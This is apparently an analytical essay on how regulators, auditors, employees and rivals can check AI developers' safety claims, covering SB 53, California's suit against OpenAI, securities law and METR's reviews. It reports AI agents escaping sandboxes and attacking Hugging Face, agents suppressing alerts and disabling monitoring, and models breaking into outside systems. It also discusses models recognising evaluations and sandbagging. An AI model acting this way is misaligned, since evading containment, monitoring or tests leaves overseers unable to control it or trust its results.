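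In September the Midas Project reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since then: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead rated these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra's documents discuss human control and describe a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour as it works. But Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) relays the Midas Project's point that outsiders who do not know the tier cannot tell whether these are the safeguards OpenAI's own rules require.

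The second complaint looks stronger than the first because it depends less on technical judgment. OpenAI seems to have broken its framework if it never assigned the tiers. If it assigned them without publishing them, it may have omitted results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. OpenAI's best answer may be that its system cards report the same assessments in other terms. The company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation.

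OpenAI told Fortune both times that it was "confident" of its compliance. That is also a statement about compliance with its framework, so the ban on misleading statements may apply. But "confident" describes a belief, which the company could defend as sincere and reasonable even if a court later found a breach.

The Midas Project can publish complaints, but only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In February the Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and it has announced no action on the tiers.

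### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older and broader laws than SB 53. The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

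The state objects to three kinds of reassurance that OpenAI had given customers and the public:

- OpenAI robustly monitored its models.
- It tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated computing environments strong enough to stop a model from getting out and doing damage.
- It conducted experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

All of these describe current practice, so the state does not need to show that OpenAI made an insincere promise. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

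The attack does not by itself prove the statements false, because a company can have strong monitoring that fails. The state's case would be much stronger if records showed that OpenAI knew its sandboxes were weak when it called them secure. But the state may not have to prove as much as a plaintiff in a fraud case. Its first claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts generally treat a practice as fraudulent under that law if it was likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive, or that a particular person relied on the statements and lost money.

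The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. This claim is more about OpenAI's conduct than its statements. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

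OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

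Pusateri's argument that other laboratories have the same problem may help answer the nuisance claim, where a court could consider what is normal for the industry. It does less to answer the claim about misleading statements, because if no laboratory can reliably contain its models, a company that describes its containment as secure is more likely to mislead people.

No court has ruled on any of these allegations. If the case goes forward, the state may obtain records showing what OpenAI's staff knew when the company gave its assurances. Outsiders have lacked such records in every earlier dispute about a developer's claims. A settlement could end the case before the public sees them.

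### How much the penalties deter

A developer that breaks SB 53 pays up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes:

$1,000,000 ÷ ($50,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes) ≈ 10.5 minutes

Suppose complying with its framework would delay a company's new model by a month, and the model would add a tenth to the company's revenue, or $5 billion a year. The delay would cost the company about $417 million in sales. If it has an even chance of being caught, then by the promise-keeping condition set out earlier, the penalty and the loss of trust together must exceed about $833 million to deter it from breaking the framework. The largest single fine would be about 0.1 per cent of that, so the loss of trust would have to make up the rest.

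New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in early 2027, sets fines on a similar scale. The fines were originally much larger, but the final version caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements as well as missing reports.

Under the EU's AI Act, if the developer of a general-purpose model intentionally or negligently gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that mislead national authorities about other AI systems, the limit is 1 per cent or €7.5 million.

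| Law | What the penalty covers | Maximum | Time in which a company earning $50 billion a year takes in that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, breaches of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements, missing reports | $3 million for a repeat violation | 32 minutes |
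| EU AI Act | Incorrect answers to the Commission | 3 per cent of revenue, here $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Deceptive business practices generally | $2,500 per violation | 1.6 seconds |

The European fine rises with the developer's revenue, but with a lag, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. A company whose revenue has quadrupled since then would face a maximum fine of 0.75 per cent of its current revenue. The European rule on incorrect information is narrower than California's in one respect, because it punishes false answers to officials but not false statements in a blog post. But if an official formally asks the company about the same subject, the company has to answer and risks a large fine if the answer is false.

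The smallest penalty in the table could cost OpenAI the most, because courts can count many violations. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh, a California trial court counted about 275,000 deceptive communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total in 2022, but only to about $302 million. If a court treated each customer who read a misleading safety page as a separate violation, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could owe far more than SB 53 allows for a single false statement. If the court instead counted each published statement once, the penalties would be trivial. This uncertainty probably deters companies somewhat, since their lawyers have to consider the worse outcome.

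The wider law also gives the Attorney General remedies that matter more than fines to a rich company. A court order to stop certain kinds of testing until safeguards improve could delay OpenAI's work by months. That may be one reason Bonta relied on older laws. Another may be that nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the state might have struggled to show that it involved a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

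### What a company tells investors

A developer that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement in which a company describes itself to investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or was misleading because of something it left out. They don't have to prove the company knew about the problem, and usually don't have to show they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence.

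In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The part about current models is a claim about present facts. If internal measurements in November already showed the acceleration, the filing would be misleading, and the company could not defend itself by saying its lawyers had not been told.

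The first half is a prediction, which American law often protects. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private suits over many forward-looking statements, including management's plans, if the statements come with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. This protection does not cover the S-1, because Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic still has some protection, because courts may find that a prediction surrounded by specific warnings would not mislead a reasonable investor.

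The company's opinions also get some leeway. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still create liability if the company did not hold it, or left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. For example, a developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that it has some reasonable ground for the belief, and an investor can sue if the company withheld test results suggesting they were not.

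Amodei's pledge to pace Anthropic's work came on the first day of trading, outside the registration statement. People who wanted to sue over it would probably have to rely on the general ban on securities fraud, and so would have the difficult task of proving that he knew the statement was false, or was reckless about it, when he made it. Now that its shares are trading, the company can also claim the 1995 safe harbor for many of its statements about future restraint, as long as it accompanies them with meaningful warnings. A promise to slow down may therefore carry less legal risk after the share sale than it would have in the registration statement.

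If a company sold $40 billion of shares and a false statement in its S-1 caused them to lose a tenth of their value, the company could owe investors up to $4 billion, or 4,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A regulator has good reason to compare a developer's S-1 with its blog posts and ask about any reassurance that appears only in the posts.

However, securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. Investors recover money only if the shares fall. If a company promised to hold back a dangerous model and then sold it, the shares might well rise, and investors would have no loss to sue over until something went wrong. The threat of a suit therefore makes a developer careful about facts that would lower its value once they came out, such as a security breach or a model it cannot control, but does much less to make it keep a promise that costs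 it money.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

SB 53 punishes misleading claims about catastrophic risk, so a wrong answer to a journalist might break the law. Developers can avoid making misleading claims in interviews and blog posts by not discussing the subject there, and it is legal to decline a journalist's questions. In July, critics argued that the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI specific questions about this, and the company replied only in general terms.

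California's suit may strengthen this incentive, because the state built part of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents, though it gave that figure to an official who was investigating. Another developer that has kept quiet about similar failures may conclude that disclosing them is dangerous. But the state is suing over the reassurances, and it could use the disclosures against OpenAI only because they seem to contradict the company's earlier statements. A developer that had admitted from the start that its sandboxes might fail would have given the state less to use against it.

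SB 53 also makes some disclosures compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General asks for it.

The law does not specify how precise the compulsory documents must be, so a company can make its framework almost unenforceable by promising "appropriate" safeguards for "severe" risks instead of setting exact thresholds. The small fines give companies little reason to do this, since no company would rewrite its safety policy to avoid a fine worth ten minutes of its income. Bad publicity and the prospect of a larger suit are stronger reasons to be vague.

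OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence. After the February dispute over ambiguous wording, it published a framework with numbered tiers, which is more precise than a company would write if it only wanted to avoid liability. By September the Midas Project was citing missing tiers to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI has said it will update the framework as capabilities, evaluations and regulations develop. SB 53 would allow it to comply in future either by publishing a tier for every model or by deleting the tiers.

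## How much can auditors, employees and rivals check?

SB 53 requires developers to publish documents but lets them decide how much to include. Some companies may reveal more than the law requires, because a regulator is likely to assume the worst about a company that withholds its test results. Under the right conditions, that suspicion alone is enough to make nearly every company disclose.

### Why silence can be bad news

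In Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer can say anything about the danger of its system. Suppose instead that it has test results, which it can withhold but cannot fake. Three developers have systems with danger levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The regulator knows these numbers but not which developer has which. It matches each developer's safeguards to the level of danger it expects from that developer's system, and every developer wants its own safeguards as light as possible.

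If all three companies stay silent, the regulator sets safeguards of 0.5 for each. The company with the safest system then gains by showing its results, because its safeguards fall to 0.2. The two companies still silent must have dangers of 0.5 and 0.8, so the regulator raises their safeguards to 0.65. That gives the middle company a reason to show its results too. Only the most dangerous system is left, and the regulator sets safeguards of 0.8 for it without having seen its results.

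Economists call this unravelling, and trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. The regulator learns everything without compelling anyone to disclose, as long as it knows the results exist, can check them, and assumes the worst about companies that hide them.

### Why developers stay silent anyway

AI developers do not show everything. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two usual explanations for why companies withhold evidence, which are that showing it is costly and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any.

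Showing results can hurt a company because they reveal how it trained its model. Suppose this hurts a company as much as an extra 0.2 of safeguards would. The company with the safest system still shows its results. The middle company's total burden would be 0.7 if it showed them and 0.65 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent, and the regulator's safeguards are too strict for it and too light for the most dangerous system. But if the regulator assumes that every silent company has the most dangerous system and sets safeguards of 0.8, the middle company shows its results. Only the company with the most dangerous system then stays silent, so this harsher assumption is also correct.

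Bertomeu and colleagues find that even where full disclosure is stable, an outcome in which some companies withhold evidence is usually stable too. How harshly a regulator judges silence can therefore affect how much companies disclose. But if the secret were worth more than 0.3, the middle company would keep it however harsh the regulator was. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, only the company knows how much it would lose by disclosing, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a dangerous system or protecting a valuable secret.

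Now suppose that showing results costs nothing, but half of all developers have not run the tests and cannot prove that they haven't. The most dangerous tested company can hide among them by staying silent. A silent company is then either untested, with an average danger of 0.5, or tested, with a danger of 0.8, and the regulator's best response to silence is 0.575. If only one developer in ten had no results, that response would be 0.725, and the company would gain much less by hiding.

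A developer can plausibly claim not to have the evidence it is asked for, because such claims are sometimes true. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, helped the company find these transcripts in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A regulator that had asked in July for every such incident would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

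### Reading a redacted report

Readers who follow the logic of unravelling and assume the worst about the missing passages in a redacted report would often be wrong. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions in November 2026 by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He was claiming that disclosure would harm the public as well as the company, but a company hiding something embarrassing could say the same.

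An outsider who has read the missing passages can settle some of the doubt. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, publishes a statement about the developer's redactions with its reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to METR's conclusions. METR saw drafts both with and without the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

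Readers of such a statement learn whether the hidden material would change the conclusion, but not what the material is. They still have to trust METR, and how much trust they need depends on what METR saw and who controlled the text.

### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Its contents page lists eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely".

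Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

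Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

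The reason METR agreed with Anthropic matters more to an official than the agreement itself. Reassurance based on a model's limited capability lapses when the company trains a more capable one, while reassurance based on good safeguards might last longer.

Anthropic let such a critical review appear, which counts somewhat in its favour. But when a company can veto publication, outsiders cannot know how many unfavourable reviews it has stopped. The veto makes an individual review less accurate only if the reviewers soften their findings to get them published, but the published reviews as a group may still look better than the full set the company commissioned. If companies had to announce each review at the start, outsiders could at least notice when a result was missing.

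### The November assessment

METR had much more information for its next assessment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed employees and studied internal data on training runs, computing, forecasts of future progress and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

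Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

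Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether AI R&D will keep accelerating.

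The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, that its staff disagreed, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should for a question this important. A regulator that accepts the finding of a twofold speed-up is relying on the majority view within one team.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should see enough evidence to judge the hard scientific questions themselves. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or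 disprove. She wants evaluators to spend their time producing evidence instead.

Cotra and McCandlish disagree mostly about what publication would do. Publishing the redacted material could speed up everyone else if it explains how Anthropic sped up its research, but that concern is much weaker if it only shows how large the effect is. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the material is of each kind. The dispute is also more about public access than regulators' access, since a regulator could read the evidence in confidence.

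### How METR judged Anthropic's own reports

METR has also compared what Anthropic wrote with the evidence behind it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the same part of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

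In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

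If the true figure was 1.97, the public statement was accurate, so a ban on false statements would hardly apply to it, though SB 53 also covers misleading ones. A reader who compared the two versions could see that the company had chosen the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions.

Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's work may have prompted the disclosure, but McCandlish had already said that the company would soon report where it stood.

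### Who controls the auditor

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out new terms. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would give evaluators deep access and let them share their evidence and conclusions. It also said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

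*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees now have offices, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. Evaluators at the lowest of the three access levels, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

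METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies give it model access and free usage, which it uses for its research. Anthropic also chose METR and could decline to invite it back. These pressures are milder than a fee, but a reviewer that depends on access could lose it by offending the company it reviews.

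An auditor that sells its services has a stronger reason to please its clients. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the market for ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Critics call these ratings expensive and unreliable, but many large firms buy them, partly because a company without one looks bad. The paper also cites a 1999 result by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri that a profit-seeking certifier may deliberately blur its findings to attract more customers. The pressure behind unravelling can therefore push every AI developer to hire an auditor, even if the audits reveal little. The White House accord of September calls for independent auditors but sets no standards for them, so this could happen under it.

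### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make audits comparable. The levels rank audits by how much the auditors take on trust, from the best current practice to audits that nobody can yet perform.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can establish | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Already done at best; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
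| AAL-2 | Sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Takes progressively less for granted about all relevant systems, decisions and risks | At AAL-4, that the company is not deceiving the auditor in any significant way | Not yet technically or organisationally possible |

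An AAL-1 audit could confirm that a withheld capability exists. An AAL-2 audit could probably examine how a company uses a model internally and whether it follows its own safety framework. An auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to verify that a company has no stronger model internally, because a company making that claim falsely would be hiding the evidence. No level covers whether a company will keep a promise years later.

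Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, since a model can do harm without going on sale. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which may happen within days or weeks. To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of listed American companies.

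### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Much of what auditors know about a model comes from behavioural tests, in which they give it tasks and record what it does. These tests are good at showing that a model can do something, but much worse at showing that it cannot or will not, which is usually what the most important safety claims are about.

Part of the difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. If employees then give it a million similar tasks, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times.

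That calculation assumes the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Anthropic conceded in its August report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because underperforming would improve its chances of being deployed with less monitoring. More tests of the same kind would not help, since a safe model and one that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested would give the same results. Critics can reasonably conclude that such tests alone cannot verify that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

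One reply is that regulators rarely need proof. They judge drugs and aircraft on probabilities, and more realistic tests would make it less likely that a model behaves differently in real use. But testers can only roughly measure how often a model recognises a test, so they don't know how much to discount a good result. A better reply is that auditors need not rely on behaviour alone. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the inside of the model and its training process too, which may hold evidence that the model cannot adjust during a test. Methods for reading that evidence are still immature.

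A model's safety results also depend on the choice of test. Anthropic has written that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It noted that results can change when a tester switches from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but fail people who need help. A developer that chooses its own tests can therefore influence its results without falsifying anything, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the criteria.

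Outsiders who can test only released models may even misjudge the direction of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to unreleased models that METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have made a case that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

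| What a regulator wants to know | Who can check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do | Anyone who can use it | Safeguards may conceal some abilities |
| Whether a withheld capability exists | Testers whom the developer invites | The developer decides whom to invite |
| How much computing a developer uses | Auditors with chip and data-centre records | The developer may not have declared every chip |
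| How staff use a model internally | Embedded auditors and employees | Redaction and confidentiality rules |
| Whether the company has a stronger model | Employees, or auditors with full access for years | The company chooses what to show |
| Whether a model lacks a capability | Nobody with certainty | Poor tests and sandbagging |

### Rivals with opposite interests

Competitors can test a developer's released models, and their engineers can judge whether its claims are plausible. They also have a stake in whether those claims are true, which a regulator can sometimes use, as the earlier example with b = 0.12 shows.

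When a developer wanted safeguards set 0.12 below the level of danger, it could usefully say only "lower danger" or "higher danger", and the regulator's average squared error was 0.035. A rival might also know the danger but want the developer's safeguards set 0.12 above it. If both speak at the same time and use the same two messages, then in the stable outcome the developer says "higher danger" only when the danger is above about 0.83, and the rival says "lower danger" only when it is below about 0.17.

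| Developer | Rival | Danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower" | "Lower" | Below 0.17 | 0.09 |
| "Lower" | "Higher" | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.50 |
| "Higher" | "Higher" | Above 0.83 | 0.91 |

The average error falls by about a third, to 0.024. When the two agree, one of them is speaking against its own interest. If each says what suits it, the regulator learns that the danger is somewhere in the middle.

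In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. They proved that consulting both always helps if the experts have opposed biases and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. If experts with opposed biases can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased experts can reveal more when a question has several dimensions. Suppose one company wants light rules on hacking but has no stake in the rules on biology, and another has the opposite interests. The regulator can ask the first about biology and the second about hacking, and neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini found that a similar division of questions usually exists, however large the biases, unless the experts' biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite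 directions.

These models assume that both speakers know the truth. Rivals know much less about each other's unreleased models than about released ones, so their testimony is weakest on unreleased models, where a regulator most needs it. Adding a witness may also lead each one to disclose less. In the example, the developer's threshold for admitting "higher danger" rises from 0.74 when it speaks alone to 0.83 when there is a second speaker. Bertomeu and colleagues cite a similar result by Navin Kartik and colleagues (2026) from a different model, in which companies pay to show evidence and adding another speaker can lead the others to disclose less.

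### When rivals agree

Agreement between competitors is weak evidence if they share an interest in making the same claim. Suppose a regulator gives a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a developer would be three times as likely to make it if it were true as if it were false. Hearing it from one developer raises the chance to 56 per cent. Hearing it from a second raises the chance to 79 per cent if the second has independent reasons for making the claim, but leaves it at 56 per cent if the second would have made the claim whenever the first did.

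Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted control over what evaluators publish, and both say that trade secrets are at stake. Each would benefit from that control whether or not its secrets were valuable, so hearing this claim from both companies is little better evidence than hearing it from one.

The calls for a slowdown are harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, according to The Indian Express. The developers may agree because each has seen alarming things inside its own laboratory, or because rules that slow everyone would protect their lead over smaller companies. Huang also has an interest, since his company sells the chips that a slowdown might leave unsold. A regulator would learn more if Huang admitted that the danger was serious, or if a leading developer admitted that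 it was not, than from either side's usual position.

### What employees can report

Employees are better placed than any auditor to see internal use, abandoned plans and unreleased models that no outsider knows about, but they may still misjudge what they see. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet METR estimated that overall progress had only doubled. Much of the gap may reflect work that AI does not speed up, and METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. The staff had no obvious reason to mislead METR, but their figure was still not a good measure of the company's progress.

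SB 53 protects employees who speak up if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Because the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, an employee who knows that it skipped a promised test can report that too.

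The law's protection has gaps that matter for claims of restraint. It doesn't cover a salesperson who learns that the company plans to drop a promise, and the plan itself may be legal. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

Employees can also speak collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories would presumably lose money if development slowed, which makes the letter more credible than the same request from a company's rivals. It is evidence of widespread concern inside the companies. But it was an opinion about the industry, which regulators could not use to check any particular developer's claims.

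### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported.

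The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose findings it dislikes. The messages to METR, the text of the policy and OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches by other staff would do much to settle the question. OpenAI holds most of these records and has an obvious interest in having its account believed, while the researchers have careers and reputations to defend. METR might be able to confirm what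 it received, but not why the company objected.

Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, among other conditions. Private interviews would protect employees who fear for their jobs only if the company could not work out who had said what, and anonymity would be hard to preserve on a small team.

That same week David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson led the writing of Astra's system card and was not especially worried about AI destroying humanity. His complaint was about the culture in which companies apply their rules. Robinson gave up a job to say this, which makes it easier to believe he was sincere,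 and he knew better than almost anyone what went into the documents that regulators read. He could still be wrong about how much care is enough, and a departing employee may have grievances that outsiders cannot see.

The dismissals also affect how a regulator should interpret the absence of complaints. Silence is modest evidence that nothing is badly wrong if staff can speak safely, but staff who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator may stay silent even when something is.

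## What can a regulator do with a claim it cannot check?

After hearing from auditors, employees and rivals, a regulator may still not know whether a claim of restraint is true. It must decide what to do anyway, and its options range from ignoring the claim to taking the decision about restraint away from the developer.

### Rules that hold whether or not the claim is true

The least intrusive option is to ignore the claim and set rules that make sense whether or not it is true. A regulator can require every developer to protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. Liability also works without anyone having to believe the claim. Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with every AI law.

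Under such rules an honest developer gains nothing by telling the truth, and the regulator loses useful information. In the earlier example of a developer that wants its safeguards 0.12 too light, ignoring what the developer says more than doubles the regulator's average squared error.

A rule sometimes requires only what a developer says it is already doing, so it places almost no burden on a sincere one. If the law forbids selling a model for a year, a developer that already planned to wait that long loses little, while one that was bluffing loses the sale. A regulator can therefore easily test a claim by proposing to write it into law and seeing whether the developer objects. The test is weak, though, because a sincere developer may also object that the legal version will be clumsier than its own and harder to change.

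### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

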